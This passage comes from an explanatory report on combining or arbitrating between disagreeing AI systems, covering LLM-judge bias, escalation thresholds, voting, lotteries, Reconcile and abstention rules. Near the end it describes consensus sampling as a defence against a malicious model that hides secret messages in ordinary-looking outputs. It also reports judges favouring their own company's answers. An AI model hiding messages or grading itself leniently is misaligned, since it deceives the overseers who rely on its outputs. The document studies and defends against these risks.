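GPT-5.5 ranked second when it was the only judge and third when the other companies' models judged it. The share of its answers judged unsafe rose from 14% to 30%. The change in rank matters less than the change in rate, because GPT-5.5 had placed itself ahead of Grok by only one answer, judging 43 of its own 50 answers safe and 42 of Grok's. The rates in the last column are also not directly comparable, because a different set of three judges rated each model. Claude and Gemini, which come from neither OpenAI nor xAI, allow a fairer comparison of GPT-5.5 with Grok. Claude rated the two equally safe, while Gemini marked ten percentage points more of GPT-5.5's answers unsafe.

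Averaged across all four judges, GPT-5.5 ranked third, and Afrasyab found that dropping any one judge did not change the order. But a developer who relied on Gemini alone would have ranked GPT-5.5 last.

GPT-5.5 approved 16 percentage points more of its own answers than the other judges did on average, but it also approved more of the other models' answers. Adjusting for this general leniency reduced the gap to 11 points. Across all four models, judges tended to favour answers from their own company. To test whether this was chance, Afrasyab compared the real pairing of judges and models with the 23 other ways of matching each model to a different judge. The real pairing showed the strongest favouritism of the 24, which gives a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04. For GPT-5.5 alone, the effect could have been due to chance.

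The study included only one model from each company, so it doesn't show whether a judge favours its company's models in general or only answers written in its own style. A developer can avoid either bias by choosing a judge from another company, although that judge may have other faults.

### Answers on which experts also split

Afrasyab also asked two independent clinicians to label 50 of the answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the judges had decided. The clinicians disagreed about 13. One considered 52% of the answers appropriate and the other 70%, while the four judges approved between 66% and 84%. So the judges had no single expert standard to match, though all four were more lenient than the stricter clinician.

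The judges tended to split on answers where the clinicians also disagreed. On ten answers, either two or three of the four judges approved. The stricter clinician approved two of those ten and the more lenient one approved six, so the clinicians must have disagreed on at least four. Adding more judges wouldn't settle such a case, because the experts they are meant to match also disagree. Neither Vishnubhotla and colleagues nor Yagubyan collected human labels on their answers, so they can't tell whether expert disagreement caused their judges' splits.

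Agreement among the judges didn't prove that an answer was safe. All four judges approved 31 answers, but the stricter clinician rejected eight of them and the more lenient one rejected five. This fits the earlier finding that nine language models provided only about as much evidence as two independent votes.

Some disagreement came from the test itself. Afrasyab checked the shortened conversations and found that some still contained enough information for a proper answer. The judges were unanimous on 88% of answers when the conversation lacked something important, but on only 65% when it didn't. The rubric covers caution about missing information, so it gives judges little guidance when nothing important is missing.

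### Accepting a verdict or escalating it

A developer can't investigate the cause of every doubtful verdict, so it needs a rule for deciding which ones to accept. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a method that accepts a judge's verdict only when the judge is confident enough. Let c(x) be the judge's confidence in its verdict on case x, and let λ be the lowest confidence the developer accepts. The method chooses λ so that

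P(verdict matches the human majority | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the largest share of accepted verdicts that the developer will allow to differ from the human majority. The choice of λ depends on a limited sample, so the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the risk that the sample is misleading.

To find the threshold λ, the developer collects a calibration set of a few hundred cases with human labels. They start with a very high threshold, count how many accepted verdicts differ from the human labels, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. They then lower the threshold in steps, recalculating the bound each time, and set λ to the last threshold before the bound rises above α.

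Suppose the developer wants 90% agreement and sets δ at 10%. At a high threshold, the judge gives 100 verdicts, of which 4 differ from the human majority. The upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 8%, so the threshold is acceptable. At a lower threshold, it gives 200 verdicts, of which 17 differ. The measured disagreement rate is 8.5%, but the upper bound is nearly 12%, so the developer keeps a higher threshold. In an experiment on summaries with a 90% target, setting GPT-4's threshold from the measured rate alone met the target in 47.5% of 1,000 random divisions of the data, while the full method met it in 90.8%.

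The method also needs a good measure of confidence, because the judges overestimated how often people would agree with them. Jung and colleagues show the judge a few examples of one person's preferences and ask it to predict that person's verdict, then repeat this with examples from other people. They average the probabilities predicted for each answer and use the highest average as the confidence, which falls when the predicted verdicts disagree.

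When a judge's confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the system abstains. For the summaries, a chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an answer rate (the share of cases that received a verdict) of 55.7%. For chatbot conversations with a target of 80%, the answer rate was 79.1%, and the two cheaper judges gave 88.1% of those verdicts.

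The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same population as the calibration set. A threshold calibrated on answers about violence would carry no guarantee for answers about financial advice, where Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that judges agreed far less. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all accepted verdicts, so agreement could be 95% on common questions and 60% on a rare but dangerous kind.

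If the first judge in such a chain is confident and wrong, no second judge sees the case, so any disagreement between them goes undetected. Consulting a second judge might not help anyway. Rao and Callison-Burch found that other judges repeated 96% of the errors that a cheap judge called Jev made most confidently.

### Where another expert label helps

An automated judge's confidence can be low because it has too little information about what experts think, or because experts themselves disagree. A few more expert labels can fix the first problem but not the second. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) tries to separate the two so that developers can use their experts' time on the most informative labels.

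The judge first predicts how a group of experts would split, for example 50% "safe" and 50% "unsafe". A statistical model then counts this prediction as a certain number of expert labels and adds any real labels. The model learns how much weight to give the prediction from cases that experts have already labelled, using features such as how closely the new case resembles those cases.

Suppose the judge predicts an even split on two answers, and each prediction counts as five expert labels. Nobody has labelled the first answer, while ten experts have labelled the second and split five to five. The best estimate for both is 50%, so both have a total uncertainty of 1 bit. But the first estimate is based on the equivalent of five labels and the second on 15. The uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, measured as mutual information, is therefore about 0.13 bits for the first and 0.05 for the second.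 The developer should send the first answer to an expert and accept that experts disagree about the second.

Lail tested the method on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, and hid most of the labels from the model. Adding labels to the tenth of the pairs that the method chose removed 83% more error than adding them to the pairs with the highest total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs, so they differed almost only in how many labels they already had. The method has yet to show an advantage on cases that differ in how well the judge understands them.

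The judge's stated confidence was useless for this purpose. In a separate test with loaded dice, the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, gave its predictions an average confidence of 91 out of 100 when it had no information about the die, and 15 when it had a detailed description and its predictions were almost exact.

Lail's method, like the one in *Trust or Escalate*, depends on new cases resembling old ones, because it learns from past labels how far to trust the judge. Lail states that the confidence intervals apply to a fixed set of items and not to new ones. If experts are known to be evenly divided on a case, the *Trust or Escalate* method would tend to withhold a verdict or escalate, while Lail's would save the expert's time for another case.

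### What a second reviewer adds

Both methods try to limit how often anyone needs a further opinion. Another approach is to have two models review everything and keep every problem either one finds. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, 150 in total.

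A review by Claude in a new session found 56 of the errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7% of the total. Two reviews by Claude together found only 64, or 42.7%. If Claude's and GPT-5.4's chances of finding an error had been independent, they would have found about 96 between them, so the two models tended to miss the same errors.

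The difference between the models may not have produced the gain. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a gap that could be chance. Much of the improvement may have come from adding a stronger reviewer. Adding a weaker one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better overall than adding another review by Claude. Luck also played a part, because the main comparison used Claude's first run, which found 56 errors, while its next two found only 37 and 29.

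The second model also raised false alarms. Across all the reviews by models other than Claude, 1,995 findings matched no planted error. Song traced 187 of these (9.4%) to gaps or biases in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of those, the reviewer had flagged a feature or tool as non-existent, perhaps because it was missing from the training data. Song sorted the findings by keyword without checking them by hand, and some of the 1,995 may be real defects that nobody planted. About 28% of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error, compared with 31.5% of Claude's. Someone would have to check the rest, so keeping every finding catches more errors but also creates more work.

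### When a developer and an outside evaluator disagree

Organizations that evaluate AI models can also disagree, often because they ran different tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put it about eight months behind the leading American models.

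To rule out a mistake in its set-up, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a set of difficult science questions that both had used. The scores matched, which suggested that the disagreement came from the choice of tests. CAISI also compared results on the tests DeepSeek had chosen with results on others. CAISI's set included non-public tests, which a developer is less likely to have trained on. In a July assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) printed the developer's claims beside its own findings.

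In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the model's months of public use, during which no credible reports had emerged of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

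For its main evidence, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%. Five employees at first gave higher answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it.

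METR and Anthropic worked through the disagreement in writing. METR sent Anthropic a list of specific objections on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two versions of the final review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. These corrections would disclose the missing survey answer and describe the software improvements as "modest", but they would not resolve METR's main objections to the survey. METR (2026) published both versions in May and recommended the original to readers, so the public could see what the reviewers had first found.

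Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact sensitive information but did neither. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Even an unused veto matters, because outsiders can't tell how many critical reviews other developers have blocked. Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report but did not, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

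## Can a fixed rule settle the disagreement?

METR and Anthropic exchanged documents for more than a month over one section of a risk report, but an emergency department with two AI programs that disagree about an X-ray may have only minutes. It might want a rule, chosen in advance, that turns the programs' outputs into one verdict without asking anyone. The simplest rule is to follow the program with the better record. Other options are to average the programs' scores, take a vote, pick a program at random or adopt the more cautious verdict. A more ambitious approach is to correct the programs until they agree.

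### Following the better system or averaging

A hospital can follow the better system only if it knows which one is better on patients like its own. Even then, the rule may do little better than a coin toss on disputed cases, as the earlier example of systems with error rates of 8% and 10% showed. The other system also never changes a verdict under this rule, so the hospital could stop paying for it.

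A more detailed version of the rule follows different systems for different kinds of case. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested this with 15 language models on a mixture of questions. The best single model was right 92.3% of the time, and always picking a model with the right answer, when there was one, would have raised that to 96.7%. Chen trained three programs to choose a model for each question. One closed about 9% of that gap, which could have been chance, and the other two did worse than always using the best model. A language model given a description of every model's strengths chose the best single model every time. Chen concludes that when good models disagree, the question gives little information about which will be right. Hospitals may have more information, for example if one company validated its program on patients lying down and the other did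 not.

Averaging makes sense only if the scores mean the same thing, so a hospital would first have to convert each program's score into a probability. Averaging improves on comparing verdicts because it takes account of confidence. Suppose the hospital orders a CT scan when the probability of disease is at least 10%, and program A's estimate is above that threshold while program B's is below it. If A's estimate is 60% and B's is 5%, the average is 32.5% and the patient gets a scan. If A's estimate is 11% and B's is still 5%, the average is 8% and the patient doesn't get one.

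Averaging gives both programs' scores equal weight, so it fails when one score is meaningless, perhaps because the image is unlike anything in that program's training data. As noted earlier, it also misses the evidence that a second flag adds. On ordinary data, though, averaging is hard to beat by much. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, averaged 25 models on each of four datasets, covering income, reoffending, moving house and commuting. The model that did best on separate validation data was between 0.06% less accurate and 2.6% more accurate than the average.

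### Taking a majority vote

Two systems that disagree are tied, so a vote needs at least three. If three systems are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is still right only 90% of the time. Even when errors are independent, a vote can be less accurate than the best system alone if the systems differ in quality. If one system is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.4% of the time, because the weaker two sometimes outvote the best one.

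In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A vote that took the models' most common answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and the researchers blame these shared errors for the vote's poor result.

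The models' unequal quality must have contributed too. The weakest answered only 57.7% of the questions correctly, and the average was about 75%. The vote beat the average model by almost ten percentage points and beat 11 of the 15 models. A lawyer who didn't know which model was best would have done better to take the vote than to pick one model, but the best model alone was more accurate than the vote.

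At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7%. The figure therefore doesn't justify Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the models collectively know the answer but no voting rule can extract it.

Chen studies the same quantity from the other side. Any rule that returns one of the systems' own answers must be wrong whenever all of them are wrong. If β is the share of cases on which that happens, then

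accuracy of any such rule ≤ 1 − β

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems with open answers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, so β was 5.2% and no vote among the models could have scored above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so voting could have added at most 11.2 points. With only 17 such problems, the true value of β could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

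With three or more systems, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine this ceiling. Suppose three systems answer four questions. In one scenario, all three get the first question right, and a different pair fails together on each of the others. In a second scenario, all three fail on the first question, and a different system fails alone on each of the others. Every system is wrong twice in both scenarios, and every pair is wrong together once. Yet the ceiling is 100% in the first and 75% in the second. On the mathematics problems, a statistical model that Chen fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 systems would fail on 2.3% of problems, less than half the actual figure. A hospital with a panel of programs should therefore count the cases that all of them get wrong.

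The form of the question also matters. Chen gave the models 79 science questions, first with multiple-choice options and then without them. At least one model got each question right with the options, but without them, every model failed on 10 questions. Lucky guesses probably account for much of the difference, which is another reason to distrust the 98.4% from Colombia.

Voting worked better when Chen's models were of similar quality. Across all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. But among six models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026)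 similarly reports that panels of models chosen for their diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten tests. On the hardest test, Humanity's Last Exam, the diverse panels gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.2 fewer right answers, because they left 5.5 more questions unanswered.

### Choosing at random

Averaging, voting and following the best system all give the same person the same result every time. Some writers regard this as a danger when many organizations use the same systems. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Creel and Hellman's proposal that each decision-maker pick a model at random from the Rashomon set, the set of equally good models. Suppose half of these models would reject a certain job applicant. The chance that five employers all reject her is 50% if they share one model and about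 3% if each draws its own.

Sharing a model can also hurt the employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if that algorithm is the more accurate option for each of them alone.

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) go further and defend lotteries among people. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argues that people can have a claim to a scarce good even if they don't receive it. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%. Always giving it to the first patient leaves the second with no chance of getting it, although her claim is almost as strong. A lottery weighted by the strength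 of their claims would respect both claims.

Researchers tested a lottery on Swiss records of unemployed people, aiming to give job-search help to the quarter most likely to stay out of work for a year. They trained 11 models on different random halves of the training data. Anyone all 11 models placed in the top quarter got help. The remaining places went by lottery, with each person's chance depending on how many models had placed her in the top quarter. With one type of model, the lottery assigned 32% of the places, and the share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed for a year fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

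The main objection is that lotteries can produce indefensible results. The philosopher Brad Hooker points out that a weighted lottery would sometimes give a medicine to the person with a far weaker claim. In the kidney example, a patient with a 1% chance of survival could receive the kidney instead of one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues respond by confining the lottery to people near the cut-off. They also reject lotteries in criminal justice, because defendants are not competing with each other for a limited number of acquittals.

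The same reasoning counts against a lottery for the man with chest pain. Nobody else loses if he gets the right diagnosis, and picking a program at random throws away useful evidence. In the earlier medical example, a patient whom only one program flagged had a 1.8% chance of disease, but a random choice between the programs would classify half of those patients as sick. On the four datasets that Haghighat and colleagues used, picking a model at random for each person was 0.95% to 4.2% less accurate than averaging.

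Randomising may not spread opportunities as its supporters hope. In a case study of healthcare places, *Allocation Multiplicity* found that drawing on many equally good models still left the same people without a place. The researchers partly blame structural biases in the data, which can lead every good model to rate some qualified people as risky. Singh and Castillo cite *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) for the point that a model chosen at random from a Rashomon set may also discriminate far more than the fairest one in the set. They add that the people affected often dislike randomised decisions.

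### Taking the more cautious verdict

Singh and Castillo propose a different rule for prisons in Catalonia, which have used a risk assessment system called RisCanvi since 2009. Its estimates of whether a prisoner will reoffend inform decisions about parole and the conditions of a sentence. The researchers used records of about 10,000 releases to build 78 alternative scoring rules of similar accuracy. Each rule adds up whole-number points for features such as age at first offence, and none raises a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation.

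They tested the rules on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019, of whom 29% returned within five years for a new crime. Pairs of rules agreed on 91% of people on average, and all 78 rules agreed on nearly 70%. Most of the people the rules disagreed on had scores close to the threshold. The points the rules gave for the same feature varied a great deal, so the rules were not near-copies of one another.

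The researchers then took the lowest of the 78 scores for each person, so someone counts as likely to reoffend only if all 78 rules classify them that way. The table compares this policy with RisCanvi and with the average of the ten scoring rules that the search for the 78 started from. A false positive is a person whom the system classified as likely to reoffend but who did not, and a false negative is a person whom it classified as unlikely to reoffend but who did. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that the system classified correctly.

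| System | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 5.2% | 84.3% | 71.5% | 55.3% |
| Single scoring rules | 43.0% | 17.0% | 64.6% | 70.0% |
| Lowest of 78 scores | 27.8% | 31.1% | 71.2% | 70.6% |

Compared with a single scoring rule, the lowest-score policy would have wrongly predicted reoffending for about 200 fewer of the 1,881 people, but it would have missed about 75 more who did reoffend. It would still have missed far fewer reoffenders than RisCanvi, which failed to identify most of them. It also had higher balanced accuracy than combining the rules, choosing one at random or taking the highest score.

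Part of this success comes from the data. It takes five years to confirm that someone has not reoffended, so the researchers had to exclude the non-reoffenders of 2015 to 2018 from the training set. About 55% of people in that set had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test set. Rules trained on such data tend to overestimate risk, and any policy that lowers scores will partly correct for this. On the training data, the lowest-score policy had a lower balanced accuracy than the single rules, 73.6% against 75.8%. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the cause but argue that every prison service that trains such a system will face the same delay.

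A prison could also make a similar trade by openly choosing a higher threshold for a single rule. Under the lowest-score policy, whoever assembles the collection of rules decides how lenient the policy is, because adding a 79th rule can lower a prisoner's score but can never raise it.

The researchers' stronger argument is that prisoners should get the benefit of the doubt, as defendants do under the criminal law principle of *favor rei*. Prisoners usually can't see how a score works, so they have little chance of showing that an equally good rule would have treated them better. The policy gives them the benefit of that rule without an appeal. Each score also comes from a single rule that staff can read, unlike an average. However, the policy judges different prisoners by different rules, and the public bears the risk of the additional false negatives.

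Singh and Castillo limit their argument to punitive decisions, in which an overestimate of risk harms the person being assessed. In cancer screening, an underestimate can be fatal, so the cautious rule is to act on the highest score. The next table applies both rules to the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, and two programs whose errors have a correlation of 0.4.

| Rule | Sick patients found | False alarms |
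|---|---|---|
| Act if both programs flag | 70 | 455 |
| Follow one program | 80 | 990 |
| Act if either program flags | 90 | 1,525 |

Acting on either system's flag finds 20 more sick patients than requiring both, but also raises 1,070 more false alarms. Whether that is cautious depends on what is done to the patients who are flagged. A second X-ray does little harm, but surgery on 1,525 healthy people would cause a great deal of it.

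If a rule acts on a flag from any system, the least discriminating system can also determine most of the outcomes. One of the seven lung-cancer programs in the Sheffield study flagged about 41% of patients without cancer, so a hospital that acted on any flag from the seven would have recalled at least that share of them. A developer that rejected every answer any automated judge flagged as unsafe would mostly have been following Claude Haiku 4.5, which flagged most of the financial and other regulated advice it read.

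### Correcting the models until they agree

The rules so far leave the systems unchanged. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) instead uses disagreements to find and repair mistakes. Its method, Reconcile, takes two models that estimate probabilities and a set of cases that have known outcomes and weren't used to train either model.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 such cases, and programs A and B give estimates within 10 percentage points of each other for 800 of them. The hospital divides the other 200 patients into two groups, according to which program gave the higher estimate. For simplicity, each program gives everyone in a group the same estimate.

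| Group | Patients | A's estimate | B's estimate | Share who had the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A higher | 120 | 60% | 30% | 35% |
| B higher | 80 | 20% | 40% | 25% |

In the first group, A is 25 points too high and B is 5 points too low. In the second, A is 5 points too low and B is 15 points too high. Reconcile corrects the largest mistake first, judged by both the size of the gap and the number of patients. It subtracts 25 points from A's estimates for the first group, so that A gives 35% and B gives 30%. It then subtracts 15 points from B's estimates for the second group, which leaves A at 20% and B at 25%. The programs are now within 10 points of each other for all 1,000 patients.

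Each correction also makes a program more accurate. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. A correction lowers it by

improvement = share of all cases in the group × (size of the correction)²

The first correction therefore improves A's score by 0.12 × 0.25², or 0.0075, and the second improves B's by 0.08 × 0.15², or 0.0018. If two programs differ by more than 10 points throughout a group, at least one of them must be more than 5 points from the group's true rate. A correction is therefore always possible while a large disagreement remains, and the process must end because the Brier score can't fall below zero.

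Roth and colleagues explain how this fits with the earlier result that many equally accurate models can disagree. They say such disagreement persists when all the models have to be of one type, such as rules that add up weighted features. A corrected model no longer has to be of that type.

The method guarantees agreement only about probabilities. After the corrections, both programs give about the same estimate to all 120 patients in the first group, but neither can identify which 42 of them have the disease. Similar probabilities can also lead to different verdicts. If the hospital treats patients at 32% or above, a patient with estimates of 35% from A and 30% from B would be treated under A's estimate but not under B's. A later extension of the method, by Du and colleagues, also makes the models agree on the action to take.

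In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran Reconcile 4,517 times on pairs of models from five datasets. The models in each pair had similar accuracy but differed by more than 20 points on at least 5% of cases. Every run finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit averaged more than 2,800. Nearly all the runs removed the disagreement completely.

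The researchers also reconciled larger collections of models in pairs, correcting two, then one of those and a third, and so on. The result was more accurate than a majority vote or a random choice, though averaging sometimes did better. When they replaced some of the models with random guessers, two or three were enough to make a majority vote unreliable, while the reconciled model remained accurate until no real models were left. However, the method still requires an arbitrary choice, because the order of the corrections affected the result. On one income dataset, the final Brier score was 0.146 with one order and 0.155 with another.

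Haghighat and colleagues start with the pairs that disagree most and accept a correction only if it reduces error on validation data. With 25 models on each of their four datasets, this cut the rate of disagreement by 90.5% to 99.8%. Accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6% compared with averaging. Their version pulls a model partly towards the average of all 25 as well as towards the real outcomes, and the pull towards the average produces some of the new agreement by design. It also does little about errors that all the models share, because it checks for mistakes only where models disagree. To find shared mistakes, the researchers added a step that compares each model's estimates with the outcomes of similar cases.

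Reconcile needs outcomes for patients on whom the programs disagree. A hospital can collect these from later CT scans when the disagreement is a common one, although the theory suggests that halving the share of patients still in dispute may take up to eight times as much data. It has no such outcomes for an unfamiliar patient. Suppose the man with chest pain arrives strapped face down, and A gives him 60% while B gives him 30%. Reconcile would place him in the first group and lower A's estimate to 35%, although all 120 patients in that group were upright. The programs would then agree about him without any evidence that the correction applied to him, and the doctor would lose the one sign that his case was unusual. A hospital that uses Reconcile should therefore keep the original estimates and check them for disagreement too.

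Roth and colleagues also consider a man named Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still differ. They can't say what his true probability is, but they can promise that few people are in his position. An organization could therefore send these cases to a panel of experts or, where the person clearly prefers one outcome, use the more favourable estimate. Kasey would presumably choose the lower estimate if he were a prisoner seeking parole. The choice is harder for a patient who may have a tumour, because a low estimate helps her only if it is right.

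## When should the systems abstain, and when should a person decide?

If Kasey's case goes to a panel of experts, the systems abstain, meaning they give no verdict, and a person decides. Both steps have drawbacks, and abstaining helps only if the eventual decision is enough of an improvement on the systems' verdict to justify the wait.

### When refusing costs less than guessing

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a system that may refuse to answer. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, the system should abstain when the expected cost of its best verdict is higher than the cost of abstaining. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, M the cost of missing it, F the cost of treating a healthy person, and c the cost of abstaining. Then

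expected cost of clearing the patient = p × M

expected cost of treating the patient = (1 − p) × F

Clearing the patient has a lower expected loss than abstaining when p is below c/M, and treating him has a lower expected loss when p is above 1 − c/F. The system should abstain when p is between these two values.

Suppose a hospital scores missing a pneumothorax as 100, treating a healthy lung as 20, and sending the patient for a CT scan as 4, where higher is worse. It should then clear patients whose probability of a pneumothorax is below 4%, treat those above 80%, and scan everyone in between. Without a scanner, it should treat anyone above about 17% (20/120), where clearing and treating both have an expected score of about 17. A scan that scored higher than that would never be worth ordering.

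Under this rule, disagreement matters only because it changes p. In an earlier example, a split raised the chance of a pneumothorax to 53% for a man with chest pain after a fall, so he should have the scan. But in the example of a disease that affects 1% of patients, a patient whom only one program flagged had a 1.8% chance of being sick. With the same costs, the hospital should clear her. If both programs had flagged her and their errors were correlated, her chance would have been 13%, and she should have had the scan. A hospital that abstained on every split and accepted every agreement would make the wrong choice in both versions of the second example.

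The calculation requires a trustworthy value of p. The hospital doesn't have one for a patient unlike anyone in the validation studies, which is a reason to abstain whatever the programs' scores are.

### Fewer errors, fewer answers

Many organizations don't know their costs well enough to use Chow's rule. A simpler policy is to answer only when two systems agree. This lowers the error rate among the cases that get an answer, but it also lowers the answer rate. If two yes-or-no systems each have an error rate e, and both are wrong on a share s of all cases, then

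answer rate = 1 − 2(e − s)

error among answered cases = s / answer rate

The table applies this to systems that are each wrong 10% of the time. The last row extends it to three systems.

| Policy | Answer rate | Error among answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one system | 100% | 10% |
| Answer if two agree, error correlation 0.4 | 89% | 5.2% |
| Answer if two agree, independent errors | 82% | 1.2% |
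| Answer if three agree, independent errors | 73% | 0.1% |

Correlated errors make the systems answer more often under this policy, but also make those answers wrong more often. When two equally accurate systems disagree, each is right half the time, so abstaining withholds as many correct answers from system A as wrong ones.

Requiring agreement lets a hospital adjust the trade-off only in large steps. A confidence threshold allows smaller steps, and *Trust or Escalate* sets its threshold to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit.

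### Abstaining when retrained models disagree

An organization with only one system can create its own disagreements by retraining it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on random resamples of the same data and had them all classify each new case. They define self-consistency as the probability that two of the models, picked at random, give the same answer. If B₀ of the B models answer "no" and B₁ answer "yes", then

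self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

Self-consistency is 1 when every model agrees and about 0.5 when they split evenly. The researchers took the majority's answer if self-consistency was at least 0.75, and abstained otherwise. This threshold requires more than a 75% majority. With 101 models, at least 87 must agree, because 14 dissenters give a self-consistency of 0.76 and 15 give 0.74.

In a test on a standard dataset about American incomes, the method used random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. A single model was wrong about 17% of people. With abstention, 8% of the answers given were wrong, as were close to 40% of those withheld. The method found the hard cases, although most of the answers it withheld would have been right.

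Abstaining can leave a very large share of cases unanswered. On the COMPAS data about defendants, almost half of the cases fell below the 0.75 threshold, and the models split almost evenly on nearly a quarter. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried a version in which each of the 101 votes was the majority vote of many models. These votes varied less, so the system abstained less often, but on the income data the error rate among answered cases rose from 8% to 14%.

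Self-consistency ignores how confident each model is. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use confidence in a method for deciding which of an ensemble's answers a person should check. The score for each case is

score = distance of the average prediction from 50% − average change in the models' predictions when the input changes slightly

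Suppose five models give a case an average probability of 0.90, which is 0.40 from an even split. If tiny changes to the input move the models' predictions by 0.05 on average, subtracting that movement gives a score of 0.35. If they move the predictions by 0.25, the score is 0.15. With a threshold of 0.25, the system would answer at the higher score and send the case to a person at the lower one, although the average prediction is the same.

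Banerjee and colleagues tested this on a language task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. A single model's score missed about 40% of its errors. With three models, the score missed about 25%, and with 100, about 15%. Going from three models to ten gave most of the remaining improvement, so a developer wouldn't need 100.

This required a lot of human work. The researchers capped the share of cases the system could send to people at 15 percentage points above its error rate, or about a third of all cases for this task. They also assumed that the person always gives the right answer. They made the small changes in a model's internal representation of the input, which a hospital usually can't access in a product it has bought.

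Both methods retrain one kind of model on the same or similar data, so they can't detect a mistake that every version learns from the data, such as relying on a chest drain.

### Abstaining when a minority may be malicious

For written answers, agreement is harder to define, because two language models almost never produce the same long text. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead compares the probabilities that models assign to a text. The paper addresses harm that no reader could find by inspection, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. If one model planted the message, it will usually give that exact image a much higher probability than the others do.

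Their method uses k models, of which the developer assumes that at least s are safe. It works in rounds:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce an answer.
2. Find the probability that each of the k models would have produced that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If no answer has passed after R rounds, abstain.

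Suppose there are three models and the developer trusts that two are safe. If the models' probabilities of producing an answer are 8%, 9% and 10%, the method accepts that answer 94% of the time (8.5/9). If the probabilities are 0.1%, 0.1% and 30%, it accepts the answer only 1% of the time.

This leads to a guarantee. The chance that a round produces a given answer is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying that by the chance of acceptance leaves just the average of the s lowest, which can't be more than the average among the safe models. Over R rounds, therefore,

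probability of an unsafe answer ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

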